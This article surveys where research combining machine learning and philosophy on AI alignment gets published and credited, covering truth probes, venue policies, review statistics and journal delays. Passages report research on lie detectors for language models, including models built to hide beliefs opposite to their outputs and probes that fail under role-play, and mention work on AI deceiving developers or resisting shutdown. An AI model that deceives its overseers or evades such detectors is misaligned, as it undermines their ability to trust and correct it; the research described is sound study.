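# Publication venues and academic credit for research spanning machine learning and philosophy

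## Hybrid research and the argument about credit

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Some of this work combines machine learning and philosophy. Researchers who ask what it would take for a language model to have beliefs, or whose values a model should follow, need to know how developers build and train these models. The two fields publish in different venues, review papers differently and hire different kinds of researchers. Some people worry that neither field properly rewards work that spans both, and that this keeps researchers from making a career of it.

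### A question that needs both fields

Truth probes are a good example of hybrid research. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher runs many statements labelled true or false through the model ("Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain"), records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. In the simplest version, the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers and outputs "true" when the sum passes a threshold. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth. This leaves open whether the model believes the statements the probe marks as true.

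Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who built one of the early probes in 2023, described their project as extracting the model's internal belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts what followed. (Mechanistic interpretability explains trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them.) Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, showed that existing probes generalised badly. They also argued that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour suited to its content. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall, but trees have no beliefs about rain. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problem, and altered activations directly to see whether the model's outputs changed as they should. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein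 proposed four criteria for belief-like states (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), which a model can meet to varying degrees.

A philosopher can argue that belief has to guide behaviour, but testing whether a pattern of activations guides behaviour takes someone who can intervene on the network. The machine-learning researcher who runs that intervention still needs a reason to call the result a belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, acknowledges that attributing beliefs to models is contested, and treats an answer as a belief when it stays consistent across related questions. Larger models pass these checks more often, which the paper counts as evidence that it is appropriate to study belief in them. Consistency is a reasonable working measure, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that a model can play a part consistently.

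Role-play is a problem for the probes too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that they often fail when a model adopts a persona whose views contradict the facts, and that they detect concepts that merely correlate with truth. Better training data might fix part of this, but the rest is a question of whether the probe was supposed to find the character's belief or the model's.

Cooney and Africa (2026) encountered the same difficulty in engineering work, which they describe in *Did you lie?*. Testing a lie detector requires a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it outputs. They found that many models earlier researchers had trained for this purpose did not meet that requirement, which makes past results, good and bad, hard to interpret. They built 13 replacements and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs. They also tested four detectors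 on prompted lying across 31 openly available models. All four worked better on more capable models, but Cooney and Africa conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their verification step treats written reasoning as evidence of belief, an assumption a philosopher would want to examine before accepting the 13 replacements as a standard.

### Hybrid work, credit and influence

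Research on AI alignment is *hybrid work* when assessing its main claim requires both machine-learning and philosophical competence. A paper on training methods that quotes Aristotle in its introduction does not qualify, because its main claim can be assessed without philosophical competence. A *hybrid role* is a job or career in which the employer expects hybrid work, whichever field the person trained in. This includes machine-learning researchers who take up questions about belief and philosophers who learn to run probes.

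*Credit* is recognition for a piece of research that helps its author get jobs, promotion, grants or standing. Much of it depends on *certification*, a venue's public statement that a work met its standard in peer review. *Archival publication* makes one version of a work the permanent version of record and normally rules out publishing the same work in another venue. A philosopher and a computer scientist who write a paper together therefore have to choose one venue, which may benefit one of them more than the other.

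Credit is separate from influence. Levinstein and Herrmann's critique changed how Marks and Tegmark designed their experiments, but whether it helped either philosopher get a job depends on where it appeared and who read their applications. An essay that circulates only online can change what a whole field works on without giving its author anything that a hiring or tenure committee counts. An article that almost nobody reads can still help its author get tenure because a respected journal published it.

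Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that disciplinary boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, how they set norms for judging research, and whom the public treats as an expert. They expect these effects to be stronger where journals, conferences, funders and departments have firmly established the boundary. They count AI safety as a discipline in the loose sense of a recognisably cohesive community of researchers, which does not require its own departments. This leaves the departments of older fields to do most of the judging when AI safety researchers seek university posts.

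### How the two fields publish

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through large yearly conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit full papers by a fixed deadline, reviewers return scores and comments, and a decision usually follows within a few months. An accepted paper is an archival publication and counts much as a journal article does in other fields. Machine learning journals matter less. Papers commonly have several authors and sometimes dozens. By convention, the first author did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Williams and colleagues, nine authors from philosophy and computer science, followed the field's habits and wrote for a conference track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result.

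Philosophers publish in journals and books. An author can usually submit to a journal at any time of year, but generally to only one at a time, and may wait many months for a verdict. Most articles have a single author, so a reader of a CV knows who made the argument. To a machine-learning researcher, two solo articles in three years can look like a slow start. Philosophers also present papers at conferences, often the same paper at several, to get objections before submitting it to a journal. A list of conference papers can therefore look to a philosopher like a list of talks.

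### How physiologists and philosophers made psychology

People have built careers between two fields before. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, the sociologists Ben-David and Collins (1966) asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany in the late nineteenth century when the ideas behind it had long been available in several countries. Publications in experimental and physiological psychology rose from 34 in the decade ending in 1866 to 246 in the decade ending in 1896. The usual explanation was that knowledge piled up until people had to specialise. Ben-David and Collins thought that an idea could instead grow into a discipline once people saw in it a new kind of job and a new professional identity, and that the growth in research would follow.

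They called the mechanism *role hybridization*. A scholar who moves into a field with lower standing tries to keep the standing of the old one by applying its methods to the new field's material. Scholars had reason to leave German physiology because chairs rarely opened up. Universities created fifteen chairs in it between 1850 and 1864 and gave them to men of about the same age, who then held them for decades. From 1873 to 1910, the number of physiology chairs grew only from 19 to 21, while chairs in philosophy grew from 40 to 48. Among scholars who qualified to teach in the medical faculties in the 1870s, 24 per cent never rose above the rank of private lecturer, compared with about 14 per cent in the philosophical faculties. Twenty years earlier, the odds of promotion had been slightly better in the medical faculties.

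Wilhelm Wundt began as a physiologist, but Heidelberg passed him over for its chair of physiology in 1871. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, he took a chair in "inductive philosophy" at Zürich in 1874 and a chair of philosophy at Leipzig a year later, and in 1879 Leipzig recognised his room of equipment as a laboratory, the first in the world devoted to psychology. He applied the experimental method of physiology to questions that philosophers had treated as theirs.

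Ben-David and Collins named three conditions for this to happen:

- Scholars in both fields hold academic posts, and are not amateurs.
- The field they move into offers better chances of a post than the field they leave.
- The field they move into has lower academic standing, which gives newcomers a reason to hold on to their old methods.

Germany met all three conditions. France met the first, the second only weakly, and the third not at all, because prestige attached to individuals rather than disciplines. In Britain, people could make a reputation in physiology or philosophy without a university post, which Ben-David and Collins saw as one reason no new discipline formed there. The United States before 1880 had almost no research posts to compete for. Ben-David and Collins also distinguished role hybridization from the hybridization of ideas alone. Gustav Fechner brought experimental measurement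 into philosophical psychology in the 1850s and influenced several of the founders, but he left no school and did not change anyone's professional role.

The main historical objection is that the mechanism fits only Wundt. Of the five founders whom Ben-David and Collins identify in Germany, the other four came from philosophy, so a shortage of physiology chairs cannot have driven them out of physiology. Georg Elias Müller, for instance, studied philosophy and succeeded his teacher Hermann Lotze in a philosophy chair at Göttingen (Kusch, *Psychologism*, 1995). Ben-David and Collins tried to explain these cases by arguing that philosophy's low standing made its younger members eager to borrow from a stronger science. The historian Mitchell Ash, in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), calls it most doubtful that their interpretation extends beyond Wundt, and cites work by Kurt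 Danziger on other reasons for Wundt's own move.

The objection weakens the account of migration more than the point about posts. Kusch still describes the leading figures as role hybrids, and notes that all six he discusses held full chairs in philosophy, including two who published only on experimental psychology. Philosophy departments paid for the new science, but not for very much of it. Ash reports that by 1909, thirty years after the laboratory opened, Wundt had had seventeen assistants, of whom five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four abroad, and only three in permanent posts at other German-speaking universities.

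The hybrid researchers also disagreed about whether psychology should separate from philosophy. Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted psychology to become independent because he thought it would otherwise remain subordinate to philosophy. Carl Stumpf rejected any separation. Wundt thought psychology was advanced enough to count as a science of its own but advised against separating the two institutionally. The dispute mattered a good deal for academic credit, because an independent discipline could appoint people by its own standards instead of having to satisfy philosophers.

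### The argument from missing credit

For hybrid work on alignment, the worry about careers comes down to four premises:

1. Hybrid work has no venue that both fields recognise.
2. Reviewers in each field mark it down.
3. Committees discount what appears outside their own field.
4. Careers in the hybrid role depend on those committees.

So missing credit limits those careers.

The claim that no venue is recognized in both machine learning and philosophy would be refuted by a single venue whose papers committees in both fields gave close to full weight. Hybrid papers in good philosophy journals and at good machine-learning conferences would not refute the claim, however many there were, but they would show that it matters less than it seems. A philosopher who wants a philosophy job only needs a venue that philosophers respect. The lack of a shared venue mainly hurts people who apply to departments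 in both fields, and co-authors from different fields who can publish their joint paper in only one archival venue.

The claim about reviewers is harder to test. It is false if hybrid submissions do about as well as other submissions of the same quality, but the two fields may disagree about quality. High rejection rates are weak evidence for the claim because selective venues reject most submissions and some hybrid papers are bad. A reviewer who points out that a philosopher has misread an experiment is doing the job properly. Better evidence would come from sending the same manuscript to reviewers in both fields, or from reviews that object to the kind of paper without criticizing its argument.

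The discount is how much less a committee values a publication because it appeared outside the committee's own field. There would be no discount if committees judged the work itself, relied on outside experts who did, or followed written rules that gave publications in other fields equal weight. The discount could also apply in only one direction. A philosophy department hiring someone to teach the ethics of AI might see a machine-learning paper as a bonus, while a computer science department might give no credit for an article in a philosophy journal.

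The dependence on committees looks the most fragile of the four, at least for people with machine-learning training. Cooney and Africa did their work on model beliefs at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that grants no tenure. If companies, institutes and non-profits offer enough hybrid roles and judge candidates on evidence other than where they have published, university committees will have much less influence over careers. But the British case in Ben-David and Collins is a warning that posts outside universities can suit the people who take them and still leave the new role without students or successors.

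All four premises could be true and credit could still be a minor obstacle, because the main one might be a shortage of posts or of people able to fill them. Williams and colleagues want far more philosophy in interpretability research, but they grant that many philosophers currently lack the technical knowledge. Alongside changes to venues, they recommend joint supervision of graduate students and philosophers-in-residence at laboratories. If a shortage of people who know both fields is holding careers back, a better journal would change little until more people had been trained in both.

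## Machine-learning conferences and their position-paper tracks

A hybrid paper can be submitted to the main track of a large machine-learning conference, to its position-paper track, or to one of the workshops that run alongside it. Two smaller conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also bring computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. These options differ in paper length, speed and selectivity, and in whether the full paper enters the *proceedings*, the published volume that makes a conference paper archival.

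| Route | Page limit | Deadline to decision | Full paper in proceedings | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | 9 | about 20 weeks | yes | 24.5% (2025) |
| NeurIPS position track | 9 | about 20 weeks | yes | about 8% (2025) |
| ICML position track | as for ICML's main track | January deadline, July conference | yes | – |
| FAccT | 14 | 13 weeks | author's choice | 33% (2026) |
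| AIES | 10, in two columns | 8 weeks | author's choice | 32% (2025) |
| Philosophy workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | 4 or 9 | 4 weeks | author's choice | – |
| Philosophy workshop, ICML 2026 | 4 | 3 weeks | no | – |

The main track suits a hybrid paper that contains a new method or an experimental result. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107 that year, or 26.9 per cent, according to figures that a participant in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!* copied from the official email. A new truth probe would fit either conference, because reviewers can check whether it separates true statements from false ones. They may be less able to check an argument that the probe has found a belief. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge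 that newcomers now arrive from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, and that existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge their topics.

### ICML's track, from 2024

Authors whose contribution was an argument had little to offer a main track, so ICML opened a position-paper track for them in 2024. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023), who chaired the track, wrote that reviewers would mainly judge whether a paper presented a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure in the field. Reviewers did not have to agree with a paper's position. The suggested topics included the concerns of the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and Wagstaff later added that a value statement could count as a position.

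By 2026 ICML had tightened its format for position papers. Titles must start with "Position:", and the main body must answer at least one credible opposing view. Reviewers also look for a call to action with concrete steps and the people who should take them. The position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives".

Philosophers routinely answer objections, so the section on opposing views is easy for them to write. Falsifiability is harder, because no experiment would refute, for example, the claim that a belief has to guide behaviour. The call to action is also awkward, since a claim about what belief is can be right without anyone needing to do anything differently.

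ICML (2026) nevertheless accepted some papers that are mostly conceptual. Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three concepts of AI alignment and argue that a measure that promotes alignment in one sense can work against it in another. They call on researchers to separate the ideal of alignment from the proxies they measure, and to state the non-technical commitments behind their own conception of it. Vacslav Glukhov argues that whether two trained models count as the same model is a matter of convention, because finite data cannot settle whether they behave identically and networks with different structures can compute the same function. Glukhov does not ask anyone to abandon current practice, which suggests that the reviewers did not apply the call-to-action criterion very strictly. Other accepted papers covered Sudoku solvers, organ transplants and hidden charges for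 language-model services.

A paper keeps its "position paper" label after the conference. dblp, a bibliography that computer scientists use to look up each other's publications, lists position papers as a separate track in its entry *42nd ICML 2025* (2025). A committee member reading a CV can therefore see at once that a paper argued for a view.

### The NeurIPS pilot of 2025

NeurIPS ran its first position track in 2025. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), credited ICML's example but wanted the two tracks to be distinct. They counted 657 submissions by the deadline and desk-rejected 140 of them (21 per cent), after checking each rejection twice. Some of the rejected papers had arguments the chairs could not follow, or titles that did not reflect the argument. In others, which the chairs called "semi-technical", the authors argued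 that the field should adopt their own method and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs thought technical reviewers should judge those papers.

The NeurIPS position-paper track received nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and desk rejections (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs accepted 40 of those 496, or about 8 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent in the main track. The accepted papers were about 6 per cent of all submissions to the position-paper track.

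Much of this was deliberate. The chairs wanted a small group of papers that they could promote with new presentation formats and help from communication specialists. Because they had decided in advance to accept few papers of any kind, the low acceptance rate is weak evidence of bias against philosophy. But they also passed over some papers of high technical merit because these needed specialised expertise that might limit wider discussion. That is a bad criterion for hybrid work, and it would have hurt a careful paper on belief attribution even in a year when more papers were accepted.

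The reviewing also went badly. The chairs had replaced authors' written replies to reviewers with a survey, and authors complained that they could not discuss possible changes. About 35 per cent of reviewers were unresponsive. Decisions came so late that some authors missed other conferences' deadlines, which can delay a machine-learning researcher by most of a year.

### What the 2026 call allows

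For the track's second year, NeurIPS rewrote the call in terms more welcoming to philosophers. Authors can support a position with "arguments from reasoning" as well as with experiments or an analysis of the literature, and they can use methods from any discipline. They should not assume that readers know the subject, and they have to explain why some part of the NeurIPS community should care about it. They can name the disciplines or methods they relied on, which helps the chairs assign reviewers and keep track of who is submitting. A section on opposing views is optional. Claims about machine-learning systems still have to rest on technical research, not on reasoning alone.

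One of the three chairs, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. In a notice that the aggregator Feedbagel reproduced, NeurIPS also asked experts "from a diverse range of disciplines" to volunteer as area chairs, who oversee the reviewers for a batch of papers.

Many people also complained that the 2025 track was biased against technical topics. NeurIPS (2026) attributed the complaints partly to methods papers that belonged in another track, but the chairs conceded that their reviewers' expertise might have been too narrow. For 2026, they decided to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, bring back discussion between authors and reviewers, and give more weight to the quality of a paper's argument and less to how much discussion it might provoke. Philosophers should benefit from the new weight on argument, but the shared pool probably means that more of their reviewers will come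 from machine learning, unless enough philosophers volunteer and the chairs use the discipline labels to find them.

NeurIPS creates a bigger difficulty for hybrid papers by not letting its tracks overlap. Levinstein and Herrmann's critique of truth probes, for example, combined tests with a philosophical argument. Anyone submitting a paper like that to the 2026 position track would have had to explain, in at most 250 words, why it did not belong elsewhere, and the chairs could have rejected it if the tests alone clearly qualified it for the main track. The argument would also have had to become a recommendation, because a position paper must defend a view about what should be done. "Stop reporting probe accuracy as evidence of belief" would qualify, but the more interesting claim, "Current probes do not detect beliefs", might not.

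The chairs set 24 September 2026 as the date for final decisions. NeurIPS now collects enough information about disciplines to publish an acceptance rate for each, which would be a far better measure of how philosophers fare than the overall rate.

### The rejection of AI-written papers

The 2026 chairs also required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. In early June NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would desk-reject 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4 per cent) for breaking this rule. For another 123 (12.7 per cent), authors had until 15 June to show that they had complied. Lazar and his fellow chairs, Alex Lu and David Rugamer, argued that AI-generated prose can drift from what its authors meant and leaves reviewers to check it. They also worried about who deserves credit for it.

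The chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into stretches of text, called windows, and flags each window that it estimates has a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. With the default windows of about 250 to 350 words, 28.2 per cent of the submissions scored 100 per cent. The figure was 8.2 per cent for the same track in 2025, and 2.1 per cent for the submissions the chairs sampled from NeurIPS's 2026 track for evaluations and datasets.

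A paper written partly by people can score 100 per cent, since a long window can contain a few generated sentences among many human ones. The chairs therefore ran the detector again with windows of about 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. The detector also missed more generated text with the shorter windows. Ten position papers that ChatGPT had written for the test all scored 100 per cent with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90 per cent with the shorter ones.

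The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

- They rejected 77 papers that scored at least 90 per cent.
- They rejected 79 that scored at least 80 per cent where the author had submitted several solo papers, or where one of the authors had another desk rejection.
- They rejected 22 that scored at least 50 per cent where the authors had denied using AI or had not declared any use.
- They allowed appeals for the remaining 123 papers, which scored between 80 and 90 per cent.

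The evidence is weakest on permitted editing. The chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers published in 2022 and had a language model edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permissible editing, but no errors in ten trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate as high as 26 per cent. The chairs also had a larger control group of 159 FAccT papers from before ChatGPT, none of which scored as high as 50 per cent. This puts the error rate for papers written without AI help at no more than about 2 per cent, but it does not measure the rate for papers in which a chatbot tidied every paragraph. In the chairs' favour, a nine-page paper has perhaps fifty windows of 100 words, and most of the rejected papers had at least four fifths of theirs flagged. To produce such a score wrongly, the detector would have to make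 the same mistake throughout the paper.

The rule about solo papers is harder to defend for a track meant to attract philosophers, who usually write alone. A philosopher who submitted two solo papers could lose the right to appeal at a score where a team of computer scientists could still appeal. A single solo paper did not trigger the rule.

To appeal, authors had to produce an online version history showing the paper before and after AI editing, with an analysis demonstrating that the AI had added no new substance. Someone who had followed the rule but kept no earlier drafts would have struggled to do this in under two weeks. The chairs accepted that there would be borderline cases, and thought that authors who use AI heavily should have to prove that they used it well.

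Position papers consist almost entirely of prose, so the track would quickly lose its standing if people came to believe it published machine-written opinion. The chairs' strictness may therefore protect the credit that accepted authors receive. Other venues have different rules. ICML lets authors use AI to help with writing if they take responsibility for the result, while AIES bans generated text but lets authors use AI to polish their own writing.

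### FAccT and AIES

FAccT and AIES treat philosophical argument as an ordinary kind of contribution. FAccT has a focus area called "normative foundations and implications" for work that draws on epistemology, the philosophy of science, and moral and political philosophy. FAccT (2025) explicitly encouraged philosophers to submit when it announced its call for papers.

FAccT accepted 33 per cent of submissions in 2026 (325 of 985; FAccT 2026), up from 26.8 per cent in 2025 (218 of 812; FAccT 2025). The chairs attribute the increase partly to a new revise-and-resubmit stage. They accepted 109 papers outright and invited revisions of 304 others, of which they accepted 216. Philosophy journals use the same procedure, but they rarely expect revisions within three and a half weeks, as FAccT did. The chairs told disappointed authors that making every requested change did not guarantee acceptance.

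Only 30 of the 325 accepted papers had normative foundations as their primary area, compared with 115 on evaluation. The normative foundations category includes work from science and technology studies, so it probably contains fewer than 30 philosophy papers. Scope is also a problem for alignment research. FAccT lists value alignment among its topics but excludes work focused on "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing. A paper on whose values a deployed chatbot should follow fits well, but papers on how a future system might deceive its developers or whether a pattern of activations is a belief could fall outside the scope.

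AIES has a broader scope. The topics in its call include moral decision making, interpretability, and the control and alignment of AI systems (AIES, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, 2026). Its programme chairs come each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The philosopher S. Matthew Liao is one of the four editors of the 2026 proceedings, which AAAI (2026) published in October. Submissions rose from 162 in 2018 to 748 in 2025, when the chairs accepted 238 (AIES, *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference*, 2025).

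Alignment has a small place in the AIES programme. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists the six paper sessions, which covered bias, work and education, law, health, auditing, and human vulnerability to generative AI. Ninell Oldenburg, who wrote the position paper on philosophy in interpretability with Williams, presented work on other subjects at AIES in 2025: the stories that shape AI governance, and how to design explanations for the people who receive them.

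FAccT and AIES both let authors keep a paper out of the archival record. At FAccT, authors choose when they submit, and most choose archival publication. A non-archival paper appears in the proceedings only as an abstract. At AIES, authors can replace the full paper with a one-page abstract and a link that works for at least two years. Reviewers apply the same standard either way, and authors can still publish a non-archival paper in a journal. AIES accepts papers that a journal is reviewing if the authors take the non-archival option, but FAccT generally does not accept papers under review elsewhere. AIES is therefore more practical for a philosopher who cannot wait a year for a referee's report before showing the work to computer scientists.

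### Philosophy workshops

Workshops are the easiest way into a machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS workshop *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models*, held in December 2025, had philosophers among its organisers, including Cameron Buckner and Vincent Müller. The speakers included David Chalmers and Raphaël Millière from philosophy, and Been Kim and Ellie Pavlick from machine learning. The organisers required theoretical papers to have "strong philosophical merit" and empirical papers to explain clearly what their results meant for philosophical questions. Authors could submit papers of up to four pages or up to nine, and choose archival or non-archival status.

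*Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICML in July 2026, invited four-page papers on knowledge, causation, explanation and reliability. Its organisers described contact between philosophers and machine-learning researchers as sparse and fragmented. The workshop was non-archival and welcomed papers that philosophy venues had recently accepted. A philosopher could therefore publish an article in a journal, cut it to four pages and present it to machine-learning researchers without endangering the original publication. The author would get objections, contacts and perhaps a seven-minute talk.

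Organisers have to propose workshops afresh for each conference, so a philosophy workshop that runs one year may not run the next. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (22 per cent). Philosophers can sometimes submit to workshops on other subjects. For example, AI for Meta-Science's *Call for Papers*, for a non-archival NeurIPS 2026 workshop on how AI is changing science, explicitly invites philosophical position papers, including papers on credit and careers.

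### Whether one venue serves both fields

Philosophers can now submit work aimed at machine-learning researchers to several venues, some of which offer full certification, so the strong complaint that machine-learning venues have no room for philosophical argument is out of date. The argument from missing credit, however, concerns recognition by both fields, and philosophy departments may still give little weight to papers from a venue that welcomes philosophers. The NeurIPS position track seems the best candidate, since its papers enter the proceedings of a leading conference and its chairs accept reasoning as evidence. But the track has existed for only two years, and how much its papers count towards tenure depends on committees that may never have seen one.

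Co-authors from different fields still have to choose between a publication valued in computer science and one valued in philosophy. If they publish in the NeurIPS proceedings, the philosopher has a nine-page conference paper and no journal article. The non-archival option at FAccT or AIES lets them publish in a philosophy journal afterward, but the computer scientist then has an abstract, a talk and an article in a journal that few colleagues read.

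The NeurIPS Journal Track lets authors present papers that a journal has already published, so a statistician can publish in a leading statistics journal and still appear at the conference. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 such papers: 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. None came from a philosophy journal. Adding a philosophy journal would let philosophers referee the philosophy and give both the philosopher and the machine-learning co-author a place at the conference, although someone would still have to check the machine learning.

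## Philosophy journals

A philosopher would have to publish an article in a journal before it could appear in a journal track like the one at NeurIPS. Philosophers already need journal articles for jobs and tenure, and publishing one often takes more than a year.

### From submission to publication

The author anonymizes the manuscript and sends it to a single journal. At the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS), the editorial office checks that the paper is anonymous and within the page limit. The chief editors read it independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting, where they either reject it or pass it to an associate editor. The associate editor either recommends a desk rejection or looks for at least two referees.

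Other journals often use only one reviewer. The American Philosophical Association (APA) hosts the APA Journal Surveys, a database in which authors describe how journals handled their papers. Respondents report an average of 1.6 reviewers at *Philosophical Studies* and 1.5 at the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Referees mainly consider whether an argument is new and survives objections, and they send their reports to the editor. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it, or asks the author to revise and resubmit it, which is more common than accepting it. The author makes changes and explains them in a letter, and the same referees usually read the paper again. Most papers that reach this stage are accepted. At *Philosophical Studies*, authors report 106 acceptances from 131 verdicts on revised or conditionally accepted papers. The publisher typesets the accepted article and posts it online,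 often months before it appears in a numbered issue.

Editors probably have more trouble finding referees for hybrid papers. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP, 2024) collected figures from 13 journals and found that only 38.3 per cent of invitations to review led to a completed report, so an editor who wants two reports has to ask about five people. Few philosophers can judge both a probing experiment and a theory of belief, so an editor may run out of suitable names and settle for a philosopher of mind who takes the experiment on trust.

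### One acceptance from 403 submissions

The *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading generalist journal, received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and had accepted one by 1 July, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). On average, the editors desk-rejected 192 papers after 17 days, rejected 63 with comments after 77 days, and requested revisions to 9 after 90 days. Another 30 were withdrawn or failed an initial check, and 108 were still in progress.

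The single acceptance makes the journal look more selective than it is. The count excludes papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025, and such a journal accepts few papers without revision. In the comments, the philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out that the journal had accepted about 90 per cent of revised papers the year before, so around nine of the 2025 papers would probably be accepted. That is about 3 per cent of the 295 papers that had left the initial queue, not counting any later acceptances among the other 108.

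The Journal of Philosophy publishes about thirty papers a year. At the 2025 rate it would receive about 800 submissions a year, so it would have room for about 4% of them. In January 2026 it stopped taking new submissions for seven months to clear a backlog of accepted papers. NeurIPS reviews and decides on its submissions in less than seven months.

Other leading journals are as selective. PJIP lists 2023 acceptance rates of 1.5 per cent at *Ethics*, 2.2 per cent at the *Philosophical Review* and 3.3 per cent at *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. The average across 50 journals was 21.1 per cent, close to the rate for the NeurIPS main track. The NeurIPS position track, at about 8 per cent, was less selective than the top philosophy journals. Because *Ethics* rejects nearly every submission, a philosopher whose alignment paper is rejected there learns almost nothing about how philosophers regard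 alignment.

### How long three attempts take

Sam Andrews, who directs PJIP, analysed 1,568 author reports from 2019 to 2023 for the American Philosophical Association. Authors waited an average of 3.22 months for a first verdict, and 14.9 per cent waited more than six months. *Ergo* was the fastest of the 19 journals with enough reports to compare, at 1.47 months. The *Journal of Philosophy* took 5.55 months and *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* 7.05.

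Andrews warns that the reports are better for comparing journals than for estimating actual waits. Author reports in the APA database give the *Journal of Philosophy* an acceptance rate of 21.55 per cent, while the journal's own figure for spring 2024 was 1.6 per cent. People whose papers are accepted seem much more willing to fill in the form. Reported waits may be too long for a similar reason, since few authors record a quick desk rejection. The publisher's page for *Philosophical Studies* lists a median of 24 days to a first decision, while authors in Andrews's sample reported an average of 3.67 months. Both figures could be accurate if the journal desk-rejects many papers within days.

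The table estimates the wait, in months, for a paper that two journals reject and a third accepts after one round of revision. The first two columns use averages that journals reported to PJIP for 2023: 14.2 days for a desk rejection, 94.7 days for external review and 91 days from acceptance to publication. The last column uses author-reported averages from PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)* for an author who tries the *Journal of Philosophy*, then *Mind*, then *Philosophical Studies*. All three columns assume that the author revises in two months, that the second review takes as long as the first, and that the author submits to the next journal immediately after a rejection.

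| Stage | Two desk rejections | Two rejections after review | Slower journals, author-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rejection | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Second rejection | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Request for revisions | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Revision by the author | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second review | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| **Total to acceptance** | **9** | **14** | **18** |
| **Total to publication** | **12** | **17** | **21** |

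One conference cycle is much shorter, at under five months for NeurIPS. An author who submits a position paper there in May, is rejected in September and tries ICML in January can present it in July, fourteen months after the first submission. Two cycles therefore take about as long as acceptance does in the middle column. But the author knows the conference dates in advance and can plan job applications around them.

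An author who starts with journals that accept 3 per cent of papers may also face more than two rejections. A philosopher who first submits in September, a year before applying for jobs, will probably have nothing accepted when applications are due. The wait hurts hybrid authors more than most, because a paper that tests a particular language model may appear after its developer has replaced the model. The conceptual part stays relevant longer, which gives philosophers a reason to keep experiments in a supporting role.

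### AI-written submissions

Editors have more to read than they used to, partly because of AI. Maximilian Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, estimated in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12 per cent of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an open-source detector on a sample of 11,957 published papers and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The estimate covers any text that passed through a model, including text that was only translated or polished.

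The problem may be worse for philosophers who write about AI. In a comment on Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), a journal editor reported seeing nearly a dozen papers that read like AI writing. The most common kind argued that relying on AI causes some epistemological problem. If other editors have the same experience, they may start to read every submission on AI with suspicion.

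Philosophy journals have no common policy on the use of AI in research. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will bring editors of *Mind*, *Noûs*, the *Philosophical Review* and other journals to New York in April 2027 to discuss one. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on the announcement, doubted that such a large and varied profession could or should coordinate, and preferred that smaller communities try different responses.

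### Where alignment articles can go

Generalist journals offer the most recognition within philosophy. *Philosophical Studies* welcomes papers that apply formal techniques to philosophical problems, so it suits a mathematical argument about, for example, when an AI system would resist being switched off. The *Journal of Philosophy* allows 12,000 words including references, roughly double what fits into nine conference pages, but its editors are currently not considering experimental philosophy. That term usually refers to studies of how people judge philosophical cases, so it may not cover a paper built around probe results, but anyone with such a paper would be wise to ask before submitting.

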